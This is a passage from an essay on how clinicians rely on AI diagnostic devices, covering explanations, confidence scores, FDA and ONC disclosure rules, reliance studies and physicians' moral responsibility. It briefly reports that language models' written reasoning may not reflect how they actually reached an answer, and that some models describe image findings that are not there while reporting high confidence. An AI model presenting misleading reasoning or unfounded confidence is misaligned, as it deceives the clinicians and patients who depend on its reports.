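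Demanding reasons can also reduce accuracy. Explanation tools added to an opaque device use a second model to approximate what the first one did, and critics such as Cynthia Rudin consider these approximations unreliable. Rudin recommends models simple enough for people to follow, and disputes that they are less accurate. Mishra thinks they probably are less accurate, at least for reading images. Suppose a hospital can choose between the head-CT device, which misses 10 of every 100 bleeds, and a simpler one whose every step a physician can follow, which misses 15. If the two raise equally many false alarms, the simpler device is better for patients only if physicians, because they can follow it, catch over five more of its misses than they would catch of the opaque device's. Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance could test whether they do.

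The comparison with drugs supports the second camp less than it seems to. Doctors may not know how lithium works, but they know a great deal about using it safely. They measure its level in the blood because the gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small, and they know that kidney disease and dehydration raise that level. They can use lithium without knowing its mechanism because it has a well-tested record and well-known limits. Even if that is enough, few AI devices have anything comparable, because researchers have rarely tested their effect on patients. A device's performance can also change with a new scanner or a software update, whereas a lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital.

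Both camps have difficulty with a patient unlike those in the validation data, the cases on which the manufacturer checked the device's accuracy. Suppose the device flags the scan of a man who had a brain operation ten years ago, and the validation data included nobody like him. The physician can infer almost nothing about this flag from the published accuracy, and the second camp should conclude that the device is untested for him, much as a drug tried only in adults is untested for children. She can reach this conclusion without knowing how the device produced the flag, but she has to know who was missing from the data.

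An explanation of the device's flag might also help the clinician, especially when the reason it gives is plainly wrong. If the device marks the metal plate in the patient's skull as the site of the bleed, she can dismiss the flag at once. If it marks a bright patch beside an old scar, she learns where to look, but not whether the patch is blood or scar tissue, since the device would mark it either way.

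A second patient has a headache and severe anaemia. The manufacturer's documents don't cover anaemia, so the average figures appear to apply to her. Fresh blood usually looks bright on a CT scan, but in severely anaemic patients it can look much like the surrounding brain. A physician who knew that the device looks for brightness could work out that it may well miss her bleed. The physician would need only a general idea of what the device responds to and some knowledge of anaemia, not an explanation of the output. That knowledge would also warn the physician that their own reading of the scan is likely to fail for the same reason.

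The first camp is right that a record of test results cannot cover every patient, and that knowing roughly how the device works helps with patients nobody thought to test. But neither patient's case shows that a clinician needs the reasons behind each output. She would do well with a record of the device's test results, a clear statement of which patients the tests left out, and a rough idea of what the device responds to.

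Funer's argument for giving reasons doesn't depend on accuracy. He recalls patients who asked their doctors about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, after reports of rare but sometimes fatal side effects. Some were satisfied with the probabilities, but others wanted to know what the probabilities meant for them. A doctor could help these patients only by explaining where the figures came from and why she held her own view. Funer holds that a physician's advice is legitimate only if the patient could, in principle, question the reasoning behind it. He accepts that accuracy is often sufficient but thinks transparency is crucial for some medical decisions, perhaps most.

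This argument is stronger for recommendations than for findings. If the physician tells a patient he should have a second scan because the device flagged the first one and such flags are right about half the time, she has given him a reason he can question. But if a device recommends surgery over medication and she cannot tell which of the patient's circumstances or preferences it took into account, she can give him much less of a reason.

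### What the FDA expects software to disclose

US law uses both approaches, for different kinds of software. Since 2016, decision-support software has not counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or practice guidelines, and it must support a health professional or make recommendations to her. It must also let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance published in January.

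The head-CT device fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a medical device and the FDA can assess its safety and effectiveness. Software must let a professional review the basis for its recommendations only if its maker wants the exemption. The law relies on clinicians to check the reasons behind exempt software's recommendations, but on the FDA to check the head-CT device.

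The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by giving clinicians several kinds of information in plain language. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, contains the full list. Developers should state the software's intended use, its intended patients and the data it needs. They should also summarize its general method and describe the data it is based on, so that clinicians can judge whether their patients resemble those in the data. They should report validation results and identify any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. The output should flag anything unusual about the case, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

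This is close to what the physician needed for the patient with the old operation and the patient with anaemia. But FDA guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. "Independently review" can also mean different things. When software matches a patient to a published guideline, a doctor can open the guideline and check each step. When a learned model recommends an antibiotic, she can read about its method and data and decide whether to rely on it in general, but she may be unable to check how it arrived at this antibiotic. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, and an opaque model makes that difficult.

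FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure requirements that the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to impose as "virtually impossible to meet", and adds that developers did not know how to satisfy them without revealing trade secrets. Under the 2026 guidance, developers should still provide adequate background information whether or not the software is proprietary, but they should avoid overloading clinicians and put the most relevant information first.

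The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice and because automation bias increases under time pressure. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events. The agency intends to oversee a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, but not to enforce its device requirements against one that estimates a patient's future risk from weight, smoking and blood tests.

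This reasoning supports premise 4 in the case of the emergency physician on her night shift, and better labelling cannot fix the problem. Even if the manufacturer had disclosed that the device misses 30% of thin bleeds, she could not have looked that up with the patient in front of her. She would have needed to know it already, or the hospital would have needed a rule based on it for when to get a second reading.

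### The rise and fall of the model card

Another US rule applied to predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems. From January 2025, developers of certified record software had to make 31 facts about each predictive tool available to its users. People often call such a summary a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the facts included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The rule would probably not have covered a head-CT device that a hospital bought separately.

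The requirement lasted less than two years. On October 28, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a final rule abolishing it. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives December 28 as the effective date and reports that developers will no longer have to carry out the risk management that the old rule required for these tools. Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, anti-discrimination laws or contracts with hospitals.

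When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the change, and his office compared the cards to nutrition labels. The American Hospital Association also opposed it and asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to the subject in its next round of rules.

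Developers bore the cost of producing the cards, so they had an interest in reporting that nobody read them. Their report is still plausible, because a doctor with a full waiting room has little reason to open a list of 31 items about a risk score. But the cards can be useful even if few doctors read them. If one pharmacist or data scientist reads that a sepsis tool's developer tested it only on patients in large city hospitals, that person can keep a rural hospital from buying it or write a rule for its use, and the doctors there will benefit without having seen the card. Mishra has this arrangement in mind when he asks that answers be accessible to physicians without asking that physicians produce them. Without the requirement, a hospital has to negotiate for the same facts, and a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

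### What clinicians learn from using a device

Clinicians who don't read about a device can still form a view of it at work. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine prescribers (eight physicians and a physician assistant) and eight nurses at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. All worked on wards with CONCERN, a device that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. It shows a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name, and a click opens a page listing the main factors behind the colour.

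The clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy largely by whether it agreed with them. They trusted it more when the colour matched their own impression of a patient, and some trusted it less when the colour didn't match. This is a poor way to measure performance, because a device that merely repeated the clinician's opinion would seem perfect. If it instead caught the patients she had misjudged, it would seem unreliable, at least until the outcomes were known.

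Agreement is even weaker evidence for a nurse who uses CONCERN, because the device predicts deterioration from nurses' behavior rather than from monitor readings. It uses the content and frequency of their notes, how often they check vital signs and comment on them, and how they give medication, all of which change when a patient worries them. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more, and the device's circle may turn red partly as a result. One nurse imagined citing a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. If her own notes had produced the score, she would be counting her worry twice. The same score would be new information to a doctor who hasn't spoken to the nurses.

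To avoid this mistake, a nurse needs to know the device's inputs but not how it combines them. Some of the interviewed clinicians wanted to look at the contributing factors before deciding whether to trust a score, and CONCERN let them do so, but many devices show less. The study is small, and its participants averaged 31 years old and had used the device for at most six months, so it cannot show how many clinicians understand the tools they work with. The interviews about the TREWS sepsis system also suggest that some clinicians don't fully understand their tools. Physicians have told the American Medical Association that they were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered, and clinicians cannot know a device's limits if they don't know which device they are using.

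Premise 4 is therefore probably true of most devices, for two reasons. Clinicians cannot trace how an opaque device reached an output, and better labelling will not change that. They also often lack error rates for patients like theirs, a list of the patients left out of testing, and a plain description of the device's inputs. Manufacturers have some of this information and could collect more. A clinician who errs because she lacks it is in a different position from one who errs because the device is opaque, since someone could have given her the information.

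Manufacturers cannot supply a clinician's own error rate, and it is not among the items the FDA recommends disclosing. A hospital could measure it by mixing 200 old head CTs with known diagnoses into an emergency physician's training over a year. She would read each scan before seeing the device's output, and the hospital would then tell her how many bleeds she missed and how many of those the device would have caught.

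## Whether explanations, confidence scores and training improve reliance

An emergency physician who knows her own error rate and the device's still has to decide whether to believe a given flag. Premise 3 is that clinicians who only partly understand a device cannot do this reliably. The premise might become false if manufacturers attach an explanation or a confidence score to each output, or if hospitals train clinicians or control when they see the output.

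Support of this kind has to help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, because making them more suspicious of every answer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a warning led Dr. Ames to adopt half as many of the device's answers, right and wrong alike. In her 100 disagreements with it, she would follow only 9 wrong answers but discard 42 right ones, and by the switching formula her accuracy would fall from 68% to 49%.

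Some clinicians already reject too much correct advice from AI. In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 1,384 cases in which the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI device was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of them. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the device was wrong, and the dermatologists kept their answer in 487. Across both groups of cases, they ended with the right answer 32% of the time, but would have been right 71% of the time if they had always followed the device. Training that warned them about automation bias would probably have made their decisions worse.

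### Explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. A feature list shows which facts in a patient's record, such as age or a potassium level, affected the output most. A language model can write out its reasoning in prose. With all three, the clinician should be able to compare the stated reason with what she knows about medicine and reject the output if the reason makes no sense.

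Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a trial published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the map for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

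Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference heat maps made with the biased models could be due to chance, as its margin of error runs from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points. Heat maps may help a little when a model is biased, but the clinicians were still much less accurate than they were without any model.

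Sarah Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map shows where a model found useful information, but not what that information was. A doctor who sees colour on the ribs may not realize that the model is estimating the patient's age.

Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the device's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this study among the more reliable. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

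Feature lists may be more persuasive than heat maps without being more useful. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians averaged 0.357 unaided, 0.298 with a wrong recommendation, and 0.262 with a wrong recommendation plus a list of four relevant facts about the patient. The last two figures are close enough that the list may not have made choices worse, but nothing suggests that it helped clinicians notice the error. It didn't help when the recommendation was right either, since clinicians averaged 0.394 without the list and 0.397 with it.

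In a letter about the experiment, *When is accuracy off-target?*, McCradden (2021) suggests why such lists might mislead. Clinicians choose a treatment by combining medical evidence with facts about the patient. A list of patient facts makes the model appear to do the same, when it may only be predicting whether the patient will stop taking the drug.

Written reasoning gives a clinician more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2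 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's.

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
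|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much safer than the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for others. But radiologists were no better at rejecting errors with the reasoning than with the bare diagnosis, matching the wrong diagnoses about equally often (30.4% and 30.6%). They also matched 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so the faults do not seem to have deterred them.

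Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't, a difference of one case in 20. Among cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, but it did have one in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases when it reasoned step by step, too few to rule out a benefit from the reasoning in such cases.

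*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more incorrect ones. This still raises accuracy if people don't also accept more incorrect recommendations, but it would not have helped the emergency physician catch a bleed that the device missed. Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people reject incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a gain in accuracy, but all the advice that its participants saw was correct.

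### More confidence without more accuracy

Clinicians may feel surer of their decisions after seeing an explanation even if the decisions are no better. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a tool that predicts death in dialysis patients and premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time, lists the measurements that most affected the prediction and gives a summary written by a language model. The 16 participants were mostly doctors but included nurses and medical students. Each judged five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same records.

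With AICare, participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (p = .018, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference). The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the 16 participants. Those eight made 29 correct judgments out of 40 with AICare (72.5%) and 25 out of 40 without it (62.5%), a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = .619). Accuracy rose among the five senior clinicians and fell among the three junior ones, but these groups are too small to attribute the difference to experience. The study is also too small to rule out an improvement in accuracy, and the researchers did not report separately how often clinicians accepted AICare's right and wrong predictions.

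Interviews with some participants show how an explanation can expose an error. One chief physician noticed that the written summary cited a digestive disease which, according to the record, the patient did not have. Another distrusted the device because the way it weighted cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contradicted what she knew. A third doctor found the weight it gave to sodium unexpected but plausible, and said it "opened up my thinking". These doctors were judging whether a reason was plausible, which catches absurd errors but would miss a wrong prediction with a sensible-looking reason.

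A doctor who feels unsure has a reason to ask a colleague, so higher confidence does harm if it rises equally for right and wrong decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students and dentists looked for early tooth decay on X-rays. Without the AI device, they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With it, their confidence rose in both cases and the gap shrank. Specialist dental radiologists kept a clearer gap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy improved after the prediction, but their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy any further.

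### Confidence scores

With a confidence score, a clinician can see how likely an output is to be right without having to judge the reasons behind it. Suppose the head-CT device labels each flag as high or low confidence. The table applies these labels to the 945 disputed flags from the earlier example, where the physician had seen no bleed on the scan.

| Disputed flags | Number | Bleeds | Chance of a bleed |
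|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 245 | 80 | 33% |
| Low confidence | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| All | 945 | 90 | 9.5% |

Only the high-confidence flags are above the 4.8% threshold for a second scan, so the physician should follow those up and dismiss the rest. She would order 165 needless scans and miss ten bleeds, for a total harm of 365, compared with 855 for following up every flag and 702 for Dr. Bell. A confidence score this good would make premise 3 false for this device, because the physician could tell which flags to accept without knowing anything about how the device produced them.

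The score is useful here because it puts some flags below the threshold for acting. If the low-confidence flags had carried a 6% chance of a bleed, she would have followed them up anyway, so the labels would not have changed her decisions. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) asks for uncertainty estimates that match clinicians' decision thresholds. It also warns that clinicians may ignore a complicated display and read the output as simply correct or incorrect.

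A confidence score misleads when it is high but the prediction is wrong. If scars from old brain surgery cause false flags with high confidence, the score will lead the physician to trust flags she should doubt. One remedy is a second score for how closely a case resembles the training data. Ventura and colleagues showed the public a skin-lesion display with both scores. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the second, a reliability score, was only 11. A user who looked only at the melanoma score would have thought the prediction nearly certain.

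The best evidence that such displays help clinicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a study of 72 physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The displays produced a gain of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

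That trial does not establish that the physicians got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. When half of the advice is wrong, physicians can do better by trusting all of it less. The same suspicion would make them less accurate with a device that is usually right. The traffic light also depends on the three rating models detecting ChatGPT's errors, so it will show green for a wrong recommendation if all four models share the same error.

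Researchers often measure whether clinicians like a display instead of whether it helps them catch errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a device's outlines of infected areas on spinal MRI scans. When the device also showed where it was uncertain, the physicians' average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time they spent on each review fell from about 45 seconds to 39. The faster reviews are an improvement only if the physicians saved the time on accurate outlines rather than faulty ones, which trust ratings and review times can't show.

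Language models can express uncertainty in words, for instance by calling a diagnosis "possible". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports research in which such hedging lowered people's confidence and led them to accept fewer answers, but did not improve their accuracy. Like the warning to Dr. Ames, the hedges reduced acceptance without showing people which answers to reject.

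### Training

General teaching about AI explains how models learn, why they fail and how to question them. The Pakistani physicians had all taken such a course, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Language models can make errors that sound plausible, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". A physician who knows that such errors exist still needs to know about the disease to recognize one.

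Clinicians who know more about machine learning may also rely on it too little. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, participants who said they were "not at all" familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said "extremely". The more familiar clinicians were also more confident, found the recommendations more helpful and chose slightly worse drugs by the experts' ratings. The simulated system scored 0.667 on those ratings and the clinicians 0.357, so ignoring its recommendations led to worse choices.

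McCradden reads the result more favourably, suggesting that clinicians familiar with machine learning may have understood that the system predicted only the risk that a patient would stop the drug, and weighed that risk against the patient's other needs. But if they had weighed those needs well, the experts would probably have rated their choices higher, not lower. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the participants rated their own familiarity and the researchers did not train anyone. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning might have chosen worse drugs even without any recommendations.

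The evidence for medical training is better. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. Advanced residents' odds of accepting a wrong estimate were about one eleventh those of early-stage residents. Their median confidence was 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents. The groups differed in their experience of radiology, and the more experienced residents were telling right estimates from wrong ones. However, the study was a simulation and does not show how they would do with subtler errors.

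Practice on a device's own errors should help more than a general course, because it can teach clinicians which kinds of case to doubt. Research on the public gives this some support. Ventura and colleagues introduced their skin-lesion device in five ways, and only one reliably improved how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the device's accuracy. It showed them that a small rotation, blur or change of brightness in a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Seeing 15 cases did not improve the match, but participants had to estimate the device's accuracy themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarizes work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people observe affects whether they accept an AI's answers more than the confidence it states. This suggests that clinicians will learn more if they are told after each practice case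 whether the device was right.

A hospital that wants to provide such practice has to choose the cases deliberately. If it drew 200 old head CTs at random, the device would typically have raised 18 false flags and missed only two bleeds, so the physician would practise mainly on false alarms. The hospital could add 20 scans with missed bleeds, most of them thin, and tell her how rare such misses are so that she doesn't conclude the device misses half of all bleeds. Nobody yet knows how long the benefit of such practice would last. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limitations early, but says that measuring how confidence scores affect their training would take a dedicated long-term study.

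### When the clinician sees the output

A hospital can require its physicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice, and sometimes performed better with the AI, when they had to commit to their own answer first. The requirement may also make people resist good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in a person's first answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that contradicted it.

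Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy significantly if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all if they came afterwards. But a wrong suggestion is also likely to have more influence if it comes early. If the order only changes how much influence every output has, it is better for doctors to see the output first when the device is usually right in cases where they disagree with it, and to make their own judgement first when it is usually wrong in those cases.

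Experiments have not settled whether clinicians are better at separating right outputs from wrong ones when they judge a case before or after seeing the output. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2% after seeing a device's output. No group reread the images without the device, so some of those changes may have come from looking twice. Zhu and colleagues found almost identical trust in AICare among "AI-first" and "human-first" participants. Those labels refer to whether participants used the device for their first or second set of five cases, so the comparison does not test the order of judgments within a case.

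If a clinician judges a scan before seeing the device's output, her reading stays independent, which is necessary for a fixed rule that combines the two findings. This is useful even if she is poor at deciding when to change her mind. Judging first also leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the output, and reading a scan twice may affect how jurors judge her. The drawback is time, since she has to finish her own reading of every scan before the device can help.

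A hospital can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on language models that answer questions about medical images, proposes showing a suggestion only when the model's stated confidence is above a threshold. Clinicians would have fewer suggestions to check, and a larger share of them would be right. But in the paper's own examples, models sometimes describe findings that are not in the image and build a coherent wrong answer on them. If the model also reports high confidence, the filter will let that answer through. Researchers studying torn knee ligaments have proposed a different filter, which withholds a diagnosis when a statistical model predicts that it will mislead the clinician. To build one, a hospital would need records of how its own clinicians respond to the device.

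Software that withholds weak outputs separates them from the stronger ones for the clinician, so withholding could work even if premise 3 is true. Among the 945 disputed flags, hiding the 700 low-confidence ones would give the same result as a physician dismissing them all. But ten of those 700 scans show a bleed, and the physician must not mistake a hidden flag for a clean result. If the screen stays blank both when the device finds nothing and when it withholds a doubtful finding, the emergency physician may again dismiss a faint line because no flag has appeared. The screen should show that the device has no usable result for this scan, so that she relies on her own reading or asks a colleague to look.

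## Moral responsibility under partial understanding

According to premise 1 of the argument about blame, a clinician is to blame for harm only if she could have relied on the device more appropriately (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, how to do so (the epistemic condition). Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) trace both conditions to Aristotle in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*.

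### Control, knowledge and answerability

The emergency physician meets the control condition if she could have ordered a second scan and that scan would have changed her patient's outcome. Having the final say does not guarantee this kind of control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018. A system meets this standard if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and some of the people involved understand how it reaches its decisions and what is morally at stake. Suppose the hospital's doctors think a missed bleed is far worse than a false alarm, but the manufacturer has set the device's threshold to keep alarms rare. A physician can overrule the device on any scan but cannot change the threshold.

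A physician also has no control over how the developers built the device. Ammeling and colleagues point out that mistakes in collecting the training data can lead her to a wrong diagnosis. They hold that she is not responsible for those mistakes if she took due care and used the device on a regulator's recommendation.

Mishra divides the epistemic condition into two parts. To be blameworthy, a physician has to be aware of the consequences of her action and of the alternatives to it. She may not know that the head-CT device misses many thin bleeds, which makes her ignorant of the consequences of trusting it, or that a radiologist is on call for second readings, which is an alternative. Either kind of ignorance excuses her, unless she is to blame for being ignorant.

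Some philosophers deny that blame requires the ability to act otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what she does on her own initiative even if, unknown to her, something would have stopped her from doing anything else. A similar case would arise if the hospital's software blocked any order for a second scan when the device had raised no flag, and the physician, unaware of this, carelessly never thought of ordering one. Her carelessness would still be a fault, but it would be hard to blame her for the patient's injury, since an order would have changed nothing. Premise 1 is about blame for harm, so cases like this do not refute it.

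A clinician can be answerable without being to blame. She is answerable if she owes the patient an explanation of what she did and has to help put things right. Mishra, drawing on the philosopher David Shoemaker, treats answerability as a stage that comes before blame. The physician gives her reasons, and others then compare what she did with how she ought to have acted, and may find that she acted well.

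Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* (2021) argues that a physician using an opaque device carries an "untenable moral burden" when she presents a patient with a decision she cannot explain, and that it would be unethical for her to guess at the device's reasons. She should certainly not guess, but she owes the patient an account of her own decision, which she can give. She can say that she saw a faint line, that the device found nothing, and that she therefore took the line for a flaw in the image. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes software that would make such accounts easier to check. The software records the evidence available at each stage and the probability of each option, so that colleagues can later go through a missed diagnosis step by step.

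Answerability may also be much of what patients want. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients consistently wanted an identifiable person to be responsible for medical decisions. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." After an error, a physician can meet that demand by explaining her decision and taking charge of what happens next, even if she was not at fault.

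### When ignorance excuses

A physician is not to blame for failing to cure a disease if nobody has discovered a treatment, but she is to blame if she fails because she wasn't paying attention when her medical school taught the treatment. Mishra uses this contrast to introduce a view that most philosophers in the debate share. They hold that a person is to blame for harm she caused in ignorance only if she is to blame for something she did earlier that left her ignorant. Philosophers call the earlier act a benighting act.

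Internalists such as Michael Zimmerman apply the same test to the benighting act. She is to blame for not listening in class only if she knew that this was wrong, or if she is to blame for not knowing it. Blame for that ignorance must in turn be traced to a still earlier act, and the chain can end only at a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Such moments are uncommon, so very few people would be to blame for anything they did in ignorance. Internalists would excuse a physician who left a safety warning unread because she sincerely believed such warnings were a legal formality.

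Mishra considers two ways to avoid this result. William FitzPatrick holds that ignorance is blameworthy if it comes from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or incuriosity, even if the person doesn't notice them. Others ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the person foresaw it. On this view, a physician whose teachers had explained what she needed to know about a device, and how to find it out, would be to blame if she harmed someone by using it in ignorance. Foreseeability suits a profession better than the internalist test. Patients depend on physicians to have learned certain things, and a physician's belief that she could skip them doesn't make patients safer.

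Physicians are more to blame for a mistake if it was foreseeable, but less so if it was difficult to avoid. Mishra cites philosophers who think that lacking the skill to work something out can be an excuse, while the mere effort of finding it out may not be. A physician can read a one-page list of a device's limits in a few minutes, but working out how much the device's flag should change her mind takes statistics and some theory of knowledge, which physicians seldom study. Mishra therefore thinks they may be less to blame for misjudging this than for purely medical mistakes.

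The distinction between effort and skill is not always clear. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, observe that information is effectively hidden when there is more of it than anyone can reasonably be expected to absorb. A warning on the screen beside the scan makes an error foreseeable, but the same warning hardly does so if it is on page 212 of the manual for one of 30 devices on the ward.

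*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that clinicians may mistake a language model's written step-by-step reasoning for how it actually reached its answer, and so believe they understand the tool when they don't. A physician who makes this mistake has no reason to look for what she is missing. This partly excuses her, unless someone has taught her that the written reasoning can be misleading. The developer, who chose to display the reasoning, also helped cause her mistake.

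Clinicians seem to think that knowing about a risk increases responsibility. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them to divide liability among five parties after an AI agent had issued a prescription. In two scenarios, the agent stated how confident it was and referred the prescription to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents assigned that clinician slightly more responsibility when the agent's confidence was low than when it was high. Low confidence is a warning, and a clinician who ignores it has less of an excuse. However, the survey only recorded opinions about hypothetical cases and cannot show that those opinions are right.

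### Three physicians and one missed bleed

Three emergency physicians at different hospitals use the same head-CT device. Each sees a faint bright line on a scan, notices that the device hasn't flagged it, and sends the patient home. Each patient has a thin bleed and returns a day later, much worse.

- Dr. Cole's patient is nine years old. Taped to her workstation is a printed warning that the manufacturer has not validated the device for children. She has ignored it for months.
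- Dr. Diaz's patient is an adult. The device finds 90% of all bleeds but only 70% of thin ones. Nobody has measured its performance on thin bleeds separately, so she could not have known about this weakness.
- Dr. Evans's patient is also an adult. Her hospital has measured the weakness and told her about it, but it gives her 40 seconds per scan.

Suppose a line like this is a bleed in 20% of patients, and the device wrongly flags 10% of scans without a bleed. As in the earlier examples, a second scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above about 4.8%. Each physician's evidence supports a different estimate of that chance.

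| Physician | What she could assume about the device | Chance of a bleed, given no flag | What she should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Cole | Nothing, since no figures exist for children | 20% | Ordered a second scan |
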